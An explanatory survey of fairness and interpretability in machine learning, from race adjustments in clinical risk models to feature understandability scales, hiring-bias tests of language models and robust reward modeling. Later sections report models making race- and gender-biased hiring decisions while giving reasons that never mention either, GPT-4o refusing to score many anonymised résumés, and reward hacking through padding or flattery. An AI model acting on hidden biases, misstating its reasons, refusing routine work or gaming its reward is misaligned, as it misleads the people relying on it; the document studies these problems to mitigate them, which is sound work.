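Unequal data quality can cause the same kind of error. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined bowel cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern US. Among Black participants, 7.2% did not know their family history of the disease, compared with 4.4% of white participants. Black participants were also less likely to report a family history, although they had more cancer. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but made no difference for Black participants. A Black patient's record may show no family history only because nobody asked or the patient didn't know.

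The blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. The aware model included a general adjustment for race and also let the effect of family history differ by race. Its predicted risks matched actual rates more closely in both groups. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk under the aware model, up from 66.1% under the blind one. Most of that shift probably came from the general adjustment, since only 6.7% of participants reported a family history. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. The aware model was barely better at ranking Black participants against one another, with an AUC of 0.611 compared with 0.608.

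Recent studies of other diseases had similar results. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression*, a single model for all races predicted that 28% of one group would get worse, but about 36% of the Black patients in that group did. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* estimates that dropping race from the model would understate heart risk by about 3 percentage points for a typical Black patient.

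### The case for leaving race out

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcome as the truth, which is reasonable for cancer but much less so for crime. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) points out that models of reoffending usually predict arrests. It cites research finding that US police arrested Black drug users at several times the rate of white drug users, although Black and white people used drugs at about the same rate.

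Suppose that 40 of every 100 former prisoners reoffend, whether they are Black or white, but police arrest 30 of the 40 Black reoffenders and only 20 of the 40 white ones. A model that uses race and is trained on arrests would predict a risk of 30% for Black people and 20% for white people. These predictions would match the arrest records exactly, but they would wrongly show Black people as more likely to reoffend. A model that uses neither race nor any proxy for it would predict 25% for everyone, which is still too low but correctly gives both groups the same risk. When labels are biased in this way, calibrating a model to them more closely can make it less fair.

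Leaving race out of a model that predicts reoffending does not remove racial bias, because other features, such as prior arrests, carry it too. Johndrow and Lum therefore adjusted every feature so that the features, even combined, held no information about race. On data from Broward County, Florida, the predicted risks then had nearly the same distribution in every racial group, and accuracy fell only slightly. Johndrow and Lum assume that all groups reoffend at the same rate. Arrest data cannot confirm this, but they argue that it is the most reasonable assumption when nobody can measure the true difference.

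Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that bias in past decisions can reverse when a model is trained on the resulting data. Suppose the bank's loan officers used to demand more from women than from men, partly on the basis of impressions they never wrote down. The women who got loans would then be unusually reliable, and an aware model trained on repayments would favour women more than if the officers had been fair. But if the bank trained the model to copy the officers' decisions, or counted every refused applicant as a defaulter, the model would inherit their bias. The result also assumes that the bank recorded repayments correctly.

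Racial categories are unreliable. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that they correlate poorly with genetic ancestry. CKD-EPI's Black participants were African Americans, while a European consortium recruited its Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo, so a correction that suits one population may not suit another. Categories also have sharp boundaries, which some people do not fit. Under the 2009 kidney formula, a patient with one Black and one white parent would have an eGFR 16% higher if recorded as Black than if recorded as white. An aware model can be accurate on average for a category and still be badly wrong for many people in it.

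A race term can also do harm outside the decision it was meant to improve. The American Heart Association left race out of PREVENT, its formulas for heart risk, because doctors might take it to mean that racial differences are genetic. That belief could affect how a doctor treats every later patient, and none of the calibration studies above would detect the effect. PREVENT offers an optional index of deprivation by postal area instead, but an area's average may be wrong for a particular resident.

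Some people would reject race as a feature even if the labels were perfect and the categories clear. Johndrow and Lum quote the developers of a sentencing model, who left race out because "we do not want to punish people longer because of their race". On this view, it is unjust to imprison someone for longer because of what other people of the same race did, however well race predicts reoffending.

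This argument is strongest for punishments, where the person punished gains nothing from an accurate prediction. It is weaker for medical screening, where the patient needs an accurate estimate. Equal treatment is also ambiguous in screening. The blind diabetes model treats people of the same age and BMI alike, but under it an Asian patient with a 2% risk gets no test, while a White patient with a 1.3% risk is offered one. Someone who thinks equal risk deserves equal care would call that unequal treatment.

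### Penalising different treatment of similar people

A feature penalty can also act on how a model treats the two groups, while leaving the sensitive attribute in the data. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, paired each person with the most similar person from the other group and penalised differences between their attributions:

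$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert e_1^{(i)} - e_2^{(i)}\right\rVert_1$$

Here $e_1^{(i)}$ and $e_2^{(i)}$ are the lists of input gradients for the two people in pair $i$, and $k$ is the number of pairs. The double bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the gradients for income and postcode are 0.05 and −0.2 for a man, and 0.03 and −0.6 for a similar woman. The absolute differences are 0.02 and 0.4, so the pair contributes 0.42 before averaging and multiplying by λ, which the researchers set to 0.5.

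They trained small neural networks on seven datasets, ten times each. Outcome fairness improved on six of the seven, although the penalty did not act on outcomes directly. The gap below is the demographic parity gap.

| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised | Gap, ordinary | Gap, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.1% | 84.0% | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Law school, race | 89.9% | 89.5% | 0.201 | 0.063 |
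| COMPAS, race | 68.1% | 68.3% | 0.239 | 0.261 |
| Average of all seven | 84.4% | 83.5% | 0.191 | 0.122 |

The average probably overstates the improvement a developer should expect. One of the seven datasets was artificial, and the researchers had resampled three others to increase the difference between groups. In the three real datasets shown in the table, the average gap fell by less, from 0.207 to 0.159. The method was also compared with an ordinary network that had access to the attribute, so deleting the attribute might have produced some of the same improvement.

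The penalty removes unfairness that the network adds, but not differences already in the data. After Wang and colleagues removed information about the sensitive attribute from the real datasets, the penalised networks had gaps of 0.053 or less. On the original COMPAS data, the gap remained because the groups' records and labels differed. Methods that targeted the gap directly reduced it, but they did so by adding a bias in favour of the disadvantaged group to offset the existing one.

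Equal gradients do not guarantee equal treatment, either. The bank's original rule gives every man 0.4 extra points, but the slope for sex is the same for everyone, so every pair's gradients would match and the penalty on the score would be zero. In the experiments, the researchers checked the finished networks with Shapley values and found that the sensitive attribute had almost no influence left.

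The method also assumes that people with similar features deserve similar treatment. This is reasonable if a group's records look worse only because of past discrimination. But in diabetes screening, the method would push an accurate model that uses the sensitive attribute towards the errors of the model that ignores it.

### Choosing by the source of the difference

Before removing a sensitive attribute, a developer should find out why the groups differ. The developer can compare the labels with a separate measurement of the same thing, such as blood tests for a sample of patients or surveys of drug use. They can also count missing answers in each group and test whether each feature predicts the outcome equally well across groups.

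Several causes can operate together. The developer should deal with biased labels first, because until then a real difference in risk looks the same as a difference in how outcomes were recorded. Small groups need extra care, since a model that uses the sensitive attribute and includes many interactions may fit chance patterns in a few hundred cases.

| Source of the group difference | Typical sign | Effect of each model | What to do |
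|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels, such as arrests used to measure crime | The groups differ more in the records than in a separate measurement. | An aware model reproduces the bias. A blind model keeps part of it through proxies. | Find a better label. Until then, leave the attribute out, weaken its proxies, and do not judge the model by its accuracy on the biased labels. |
| Unequal data quality, such as missing family histories | One group has more missing answers, or a feature predicts the outcome in only one group. | A blind model relies too much on the feature for the group with poor data. An aware model with an interaction can give it a separate weight. | Collect better data. Meanwhile, use the aware model where the law allows. Elsewhere, test whether weakening the unreliable feature for everyone reduces the errors. |
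| Real difference in risk, such as diabetes rates at the same age and BMI | The difference remains with sound labels and equally good data. | A blind model underestimates one group and overestimates the other. An aware model can be right on average for both. | Measure the cause directly if possible. Otherwise, use the attribute where an accurate estimate helps the person concerned and the law allows it. For punishments, decide openly whether equal treatment should outweigh accuracy. |

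## Favouring features the user can understand

Even if the bank's engineered score were accurate and treated men and women alike, a refused applicant would learn nothing from hearing that theirs was 0.3. The bank could favour features that applicants understand. It would have to find out which features those are, and then whether relying on them helps anyone.

### What makes a feature understandable

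In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) describe lessons from building models in five fields. One was child welfare, where social workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The model that produced the score was a simple weighted sum, but it used more than 400 features. Most of the social workers' confusion came from the features, not the type of model.

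A feature can be hard to understand in several ways:

| Property | What it requires | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Familiar words and no unexplained codes | "x12" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing a user would naturally choose | "Role of child is sibling: false" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that the user can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason to expect a link with the outcome | Two parents' missing dates of birth, which lowered the predicted risk |

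One child-welfare expert saw the last example and couldn't imagine why missing dates would protect a child.

Developers can fix bad wording without retraining the model. They can write "the child has no siblings", spell out abbreviations and show values in ordinary units. But if a feature has no sensible link to the outcome, rewording won't help, and the developer has to choose different features. The bank should therefore rewrite its feature names before it penalises any features. It should also avoid names that are too broad. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could hide race inside a combined feature with a clear-sounding name such as "socioeconomic factors".

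### Measuring understanding with a questionnaire

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire for scoring how understandable a feature is. They tested candidate statements by having 1,440 people rate nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, and kept the statements that worked best. In the final version, people rate a numerical feature such as income by scoring their agreement with each of eight statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

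Five of the statements are about whether the rater understands the units, can tell whether a value is high or low, knows what the feature measures and what it represents, and could easily find a definition. The other three are about whether the feature should be used to predict the outcome, is important for it, and influences it fairly. Categorical features, such as type of contract, have nine statements, including the same three about the outcome. The understandability score is the average rating.

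The last three statements measure approval as well as understanding. Suppose an applicant understands postcode perfectly but objects to its use, and gives it five 5s and three 1s. Postcode then scores 28/8 = 3.5. If the same applicant half understands another feature but approves of its use, and gives it five 3s and three 5s, that feature scores 30/8 = 3.75. The bank would then favour the feature that the applicant understands less well.

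During development, a focus-group participant suggested letting people flag problematic features, such as postcodes in mortgage decisions. The researchers left this out because it had nothing to do with understanding, yet the finished scale includes a statement about fairness. They argue that understanding a feature includes seeing why a model would use it, but an applicant can see why a bank would use postcodes and still think it unfair. The researchers' analysis found that the two groups of statements measure related but distinct things, so the bank has good reason to average each group separately.

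All the statements measure *perceived* understanding, and people can be confident that they understand a feature when they don't. Zytek and colleagues mention an earlier study that tested understanding more directly by asking 35 people to read a feature's definition and formula and then calculate its value from new data.

### Choosing the five best-understood features

In October 2026, Rossberg and colleagues used the scale to select features for two models. One predicted which of 7,043 phone customers would leave their company, from 19 features. The other predicted which of 55,692 people smoked, from 24 features such as age, weight and blood test results. The procedure had five steps:

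1. About 30 people from the US, the UK and Ireland rated each feature.
2. An algorithm ranked the features by how much they helped a random forest to predict the outcome. The researchers kept the top nine for the phone data and the top eight for the medical data, because usefulness levelled off after that.
3. From these, they retained the five with the highest understandability scores.
4. They trained and tuned a new random forest on those five features.
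5. They computed Shapley values for individual predictions and turned them into sentences with a fixed template. The sentences give the features that support the prediction first, followed by any that count against it.

For comparison, they built a second model for each dataset from the five most informative features, regardless of their understandability scores. *Balanced accuracy* in the table is the average of the model's accuracies on the two classes, such as smokers and non-smokers.

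| Dataset and choice of features | Balanced accuracy | Average understandability score |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, best understood | 75.25% | 4.16 |
| Phone, most informative | 75.35% | 3.96 |
| Medical, best understood | 75.54% | 3.79 |
| Medical, most informative | 75.40% | 3.54 |

Choosing the better-understood features made almost no difference to accuracy and improved understandability modestly, by 0.20 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

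The researchers then showed 60 participants pairs of explanations for the same case and asked which one they understood better. Participants chose the explanation with better-understood features in 185 of 300 phone comparisons and 200 of 300 medical ones. After allowing for differences between participants, the researchers estimated the chance of that choice at 64.5% for the phone data and 71.6% for the medical data.

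Another 59 participants rated explanations separately, on a quality scale from 10 to 50. The explanations with better-understood features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 points higher for the medical data, but neither difference was statistically significant. Rossberg and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small. That is plausible for the phone data, where the true gain could be as large as 2.5 points. For the medical data, the 95% confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about one point, even though the other group's preference was stronger for that data.

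Perhaps people who see two sentences side by side notice which has the more familiar words, but those words do little to help them follow the model's reasoning. The study can't settle this, because it didn't test either group's understanding, for example by asking them to predict what the model would do in a new case.

### What replaced the liver enzyme

Both medical models used height, gender and haemoglobin. The informative model added creatinine and GTP, a liver enzyme, while the understandable one added age and weight.

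Readers know what age, weight and height are, but they may still not understand why a model uses them to predict that somebody smokes. One likely reason height helps is that men are taller on average and smoke more. Men also tend to have more haemoglobin and creatinine. An explanation that lists gender, height and haemoglobin may therefore repeat the same reason three times, and a reader could wrongly conclude that being tall itself makes people more likely to smoke. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, height is understandable here but not meaningful.

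A reader could have learned more from the enzyme if the explanation had described it. Heavy drinking can raise GTP, and heavy drinkers are more likely to smoke. If that is why the enzyme predicts smoking, the reader would have learned more from one extra clause saying so than from their age.

The swap also brought in age, which is a sensitive attribute in many decisions. Almost everyone understands age and sex, so a rule that favours well-understood features will tend to favour these two. In the 54-rater pilot study that Rossberg and colleagues published in April 2026, age had the best score of all the medical features. At the bank, applicants would probably understand sex and postcode far better than the engineered score. Unless the bank first rules out these two features, trying to give clearer reasons could make its model rely more on sex.

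The phone model lost "tenure", the length of time someone had been a customer, and gained monthly and total charges. Dividing total charges by monthly charges gives roughly the number of months. One customer in the study had paid 1,740.70 in total at 96.05 a month, which implies about 18 months. The new model can recover most of the information in tenure, but a reader has to do the division. If people disliked only the word "tenure", calling it "months as a customer" would have been a better solution.

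That customer's explanation also listed the below-average total as a reason to expect them to stay. A low total usually means a newer customer, and although every word of the explanation is familiar, it isn't obvious why being new would make someone more loyal.

The features chosen also depended on the details of the procedure. In the pilot, the understandable medical models used age, gender, waist, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol, and were about as accurate as the later model, which used height, weight and haemoglobin. When many sets of features predict equally well, the bank can choose an understandable one with little loss of accuracy. But the reasons it gives an applicant will then depend partly on which set it happened to choose.

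### Timing people instead of asking them

An earlier method measures how easily people can use a whole model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, showed people a decision tree and the facts of a case, and timed how long they took to work out the tree's prediction. A model $M$ gets a score for each case $x$:

$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \max\left(0,\; T_{\max} - T(x, M)\right)$$

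Here $T(x,M)$ is people's average response time and $T_{\max}$ is a cap that excludes outliers. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes them 35 seconds scores 25. The average over a sample of cases gives $p(M)$, the model's ease of use. The researchers then look for the model with the highest value of

$$p(X \mid M)\,p(M)$$

where $p(X \mid M)$ measures how well the model fits the data $X$. They define this term so that it is the same for every model above a chosen accuracy. Among the models that are accurate enough, the easiest to use wins.

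Lage and colleagues trained 500 decision trees for each of several datasets, too many to test on people. They therefore tested one tree on machine-learning researchers, used the response times to estimate which untested tree might be quicker to use, tested that one, and continued for ten rounds. Response times fell over the rounds by more than practice could explain.

The search settled on trees with the fewest branching points and the shortest paths for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and on trees with the fewest features for predicting income from census data. A fixed rule such as "use as few features as possible" would have suited the income task better than the mushroom task. In simulations, measuring the right kind of simplicity on a few cases often worked better than measuring the wrong kind precisely.

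People can't do well on a timed test simply by overestimating their understanding, as they can on a questionnaire. Timing also captures how features work together. But an applicant could follow "refuse if the engineered score is below 0.5" in a second without knowing what the score measures. The bank would need both kinds of test, and should run them on its own applicants. Lage and colleagues first tried workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose response times varied too much for the method to be worth its cost. They recommend testing with the people who will use the model.

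### Whether understandability costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) cites both sides. Caruana and colleagues, who studied the pneumonia model, wrote that a trade-off was necessary. Rudin gives examples of understandable models that are at least as accurate as the best opaque ones.

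Dziugaite and colleagues show how both can be right. They treat understandability as a restriction on which models the training procedure may choose, and split a model's error into two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best model that the restriction allows. The *estimation error* is the extra error that arises because the developer has only limited data for finding that model. A restriction can't reduce the first part, but it often reduces the second, because the model has fewer chance patterns to fit. These figures are invented:

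| Amount of data | All features | Understandable features only |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% + 6% = 16% | 12% + 2% = 14% |
| Large | 10% + 1% = 11% | 12% + 0.5% = 12.5% |

The restriction improves accuracy when there is little data but lowers it by 1.5 points when there is plenty, because the full model then overfits little and can benefit from its extra features.

The October 2026 study fits this pattern, although its main comparison doesn't show this because it only compares five-feature models with each other. Rossberg and colleagues also trained random forests on all the features, using 50 random splits of the data. These forests had an average balanced accuracy of 73.3% on the phone data and 83.1% on the medical data. The understandable models were about 2 points better on the phone data and 7.6 points worse on the medical data, which has nearly eight times as many cases.

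This comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers tuned the five-feature models but left the full ones almost entirely at their default settings. Tuning alone could explain the gain on the phone data, and a tuned full model might be even further ahead on the medical data.

The loss on the medical task is large in practice. Going by the published figures, the full model wrongly classed about 21% of non-smokers as smokers, and the understandable model about 44%. But the understandable model identified 95% of smokers, compared with 87% for the full model. Using the five most informative features instead gave almost the same results, so the loss comes from using only five features, not from preferring familiar ones. The researchers chose five to keep the explanations short, though, so the loss is still a consequence of making the explanations easy to follow.

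The accuracy lost by replacing a single feature depends on how much of its information the understandable replacement carries. Under the two-feature formula, dropping a standardised feature with a weight of 0.3 adds 0.009 to the squared error if its replacement has a correlation of 0.95 with it, and 0.082 if the correlation is 0.3. If the vendor computes the engineered score mostly from salary payments, income can replace it with little loss of accuracy. If the score picks up something that no other feature records, such as frequent small overdrafts, the bank will lose more accuracy. Zytek and colleagues add that a model limited to features people already find meaningful can't reveal patterns nobody expected.

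In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) points out that many different models often predict about equally well, so requiring an understandable one reduces accuracy only if none of them is understandable. Even then, an understandable model may be worth using when a person makes the final decision. Suppose an opaque model is right about 90% of loan applications and the loan officer corrects a tenth of its mistakes, making 91% of final decisions correct. An understandable model is right about only 86%, but the officer can follow its reasoning and corrects half of its mistakes, making 93% correct. The understandable model keeps this advantage only if the officer rarely overturns correct decisions. The example also assumes that people respond well to a model they can follow, but Fazelpour cites a case where people lost trust in predictions after seeing that they came from a simple decision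 tree.

The bank could also reduce the engineered score's weight without removing it. In the pilot, Rossberg and colleagues suggested building the scores into the training loss, but they haven't tried it. In a linear model, one way to do so would be

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j (5 - u_j)\,w_j^2$$

where $u_j$ is the understandability score of feature $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Suppose that income scores 4.5 and the engineered score 2.0, and that the two are again exact copies in the training data. The penalty is then smallest when income gets a weight of 0.86 and the engineered score 0.14. If the engineered score did carry extra information, it would keep more weight, and λ would determine how much.

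### Signs that familiar features are misleading people

An explanation can make people more confident without improving their decisions. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow a model when it was wrong. One suggested reason is that people don't examine the explanation closely and trust the model because it comes with one.

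Their own two experiments, with 118 and 161 participants, had more encouraging results. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative with help from a model, and some saw only the parts of the model's explanation that they, or a panel of similar people, were likely to consider relevant. These participants felt they understood the model better, and there was evidence that they relied on it less when it was wrong. When participants supplied the preferences themselves, they also found the model more useful, but the task took more effort.

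Lai and colleagues' method changes only what people see, not the model. That may be reasonable for someone judging a review, who can check the explanation against the text. A refused loan applicant can't check it, so an explanation that mentions income and omits the engineered score would be clear but misleading. The bank could test for this by asking applicants to predict whether the model would approve a slightly different application, and by asking loan officers to find the model's mistakes. If people become more confident but no better at either task, the new explanations aren't working.

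Understandability scores can also differ between audiences. A doctor knows what creatinine is, but most patients don't. Zytek and colleagues found that doctors often preferred a patient's full pulse recording to its average, and that security analysts found raw network logs more useful than the features computed from them. The bank should use scores from the group that will receive the explanation, not an average over applicants and loan officers.

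Even within one audience, ratings vary widely from person to person. In the October study, after the researchers allowed for the type of explanation, differences between participants accounted for 55% of the remaining variation in the phone ratings and 80% in the medical ones. Some people gave everything higher marks. The bank should therefore have enough people rate each feature that one generous group doesn't decide the ranking.

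People may also rate a feature highly just because they recognise its name. Most applicants have heard of a credit score, but few could explain how a lender calculates one. Conversely, "hearing" and "partner" had the worst scores in their datasets in the pilot although everyone knows the words, probably because raters didn't know how the data recorded them. To separate recognition from understanding, the bank could ask people to define each feature and say whether a particular value is high or low, then compare their answers with their ratings. If age, sex and postcode still rank highest, people do understand them best, but the bank must decide on other grounds whether its model may use them.

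## Telling language models which features to ignore

Suppose the bank gives its loan applications to a language model, together with a covering letter from each applicant. The bank can no longer remove the applicant's sex by deleting a column, because a first name usually reveals it, and so can a pronoun in a reference or a mention of a women's football club. Even a letter without any of these may contain enough small hints for the model to guess. But the bank can now tell the model in plain words to ignore the applicant's sex, which it couldn't do with its loan rule.

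### Instructions against bias in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such instructions on job applications. They asked language models whether to interview candidates, using 111 real résumés from people in information technology. Versions of the same résumé differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. A gap in interview rates between versions therefore directly measures how much the model relies on race or gender.

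Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement on fair hiring. Two of the four explicitly forbade favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them.

With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed these gaps, but they returned when the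 researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the settings, the largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and gaps reached 15 points with some single instructions.

Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men, although the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

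They don't explain why the instructions failed in longer prompts. One possible reason is that the simple test was too easy to pass. With short prompts, the open models invited between 86% and 95% of candidates, so few decisions were close enough for a name to change the outcome. With the company details, Mistral invited only 40%. A test can hide a model's reliance on a feature if nearly everyone gets the same answer, so the bank should test its model with the prompt and approval rate it will use in practice.

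The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that the candidate's government experience was transferable. That experience was also one of the stated reasons for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé.

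Hiding the name doesn't always help, either. In another test, the researchers removed names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college signals prestige and other things besides race, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

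### Moving race and gender signals to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the model's internal signals instead of its instructions. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the *activation*. Earlier research had found that a concept often corresponds to one direction in this space of numbers. The method finds the directions for race and gender and removes the differences along them:

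1. Feed the model short made-up scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that differ in the race of the person described. Average the activations for each of the two racial groups, separately at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number by how much it normally varies. Scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction, $u$.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along $u$, and take the midpoint, $b$.
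4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation $v$ to that midpoint, at every token and every layer.

For one direction, the last step is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

where $v \cdot u$ is the activation's position along $u$. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (4, 3), and the race direction is (0.6, 0.8). Its position is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. If the two groups' averages lie at 5 and 1, the midpoint is 3, so the method moves the activation back by 1.8 along $u$, to (2.92, 1.56). Everything at right angles to the race direction stays the same. The method treats gender in the same way. It resembles neutralising a feature in a linear model after training.

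After this edit, the gaps in the four open models were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gaps between colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction using scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

The edit had some side effects. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates invited to interview when the prompt included company details.

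| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Invited, before | Invited, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general knowledge was small except in Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

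Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the invitation rate mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Suppose that model had racial and gender gaps of 12 points each. Raising every candidate to the rate of the most favoured group would close both gaps and raise the average by 12 points. The average actually rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone. An employer who uses the method should therefore check the overall invitation rate as well as the gaps.

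The method makes a model blind to race and gender in these decisions, so it has the advantages and drawbacks of blindness discussed earlier. The tests covered only Black and white, male and female candidates, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. The method also requires access to a model's activations. A company renting a closed model over the internet doesn't have that access and can only change the text it sends.

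### Japanese résumés with and without names

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested two ways of changing the text. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored every version from 1 to 10 for two jobs. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the others were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

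Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was clear in four of the models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-largest gap relative to the spread of its scores. Llama's gap was small enough to be due to chance. Even a gap this small on a ten-point scale can determine who gets an interview when several candidates are close to the cut-off.

The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap was still 0.14 points and was now statistically significant in all five models. The instruction may have helped slightly, but the confidence interval makes a reduction of more than about 0.07 points unlikely. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might work better. Later models may follow such instructions more closely, so an employer would have to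 test the model it uses.

Replacing the name with a neutral placeholder removed almost the whole gap. This was bound to happen because the placeholder made the male and female versions of each résumé identical. Real résumés contain other hints, such as the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's test, so an employer is unlikely to get such a complete result. The placeholder also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés without names.

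Hiding names is still a sensible first step for the bank, since the loan decision doesn't need them. The bank should then test for reliance on any remaining hint, such as the football club, as it did for postcode. If the model relies on those hints, the bank can edit them out of the letters or use an open model whose activations it can change.

### Feature penalties in reward models

Developers can also influence which features a language model responds to while they are training it. A common method uses a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. The developer shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better, then trains the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. If the two answers score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

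$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance, and equal scores mean 50%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

For language models, the features are properties of an answer, such as its accuracy, length, formatting or tone. If people in the training data often preferred longer answers, the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The same can happen with flattery or bullet points.

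The simplest remedy is to subtract from the score for every extra word, but the developer has to know in advance which shortcuts to penalise. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoid this by naming the good features instead. They ask a large language model what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance. The large model then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing the rest as little as possible. The reward model learns from these pairs which changes should affect the score.

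A second set of training pairs teaches the reward model which differences to ignore. The researchers take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the pair counts as a tie, however much the answers differ in length or style. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

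where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and λ is 1. If the scores are equal, a tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If one answer leads by 2 points, perhaps because it is longer, the pair adds 1.13. Training therefore pushes the scores together.

The table shows how often reward models based on Gemma-2 9B chose the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the training data.

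| Training | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

In five other comparisons, with different base models and ways of scoring, the average gain over RRM ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points, and accuracy on easy chat fell slightly each time.

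The reward models were still fragile. On a test that rewords the text or adds irrelevant material without changing the meaning, the new method beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy was about 20% lower than on RewardBench, compared with about 22% lower for RRM. The method also depends on the large model's criteria for a good answer. If those criteria left out something people care about, such as admitting uncertainty, no training pair would teach the reward model to score it higher.

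Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, work on the reward model's internal representation instead. They split it into two parts and calculate the score from only one of them, which should hold what matters for quality. The other part should hold everything else, such as length and style. Three further terms in the training loss control the split:

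- A limit on information discourages the scoring part from keeping details it doesn't need.
- A small extra network tries to guess from the other part which answer people preferred, and training adjusts the split to make it fail.
- A reconstruction term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

The resulting reward model chose the better answer 85.6% of the time on unfamiliar maths problems, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary one. A language model trained with it solved 89.6% of such problems, compared with 83.1%, although the best rival method reached 88.5%.

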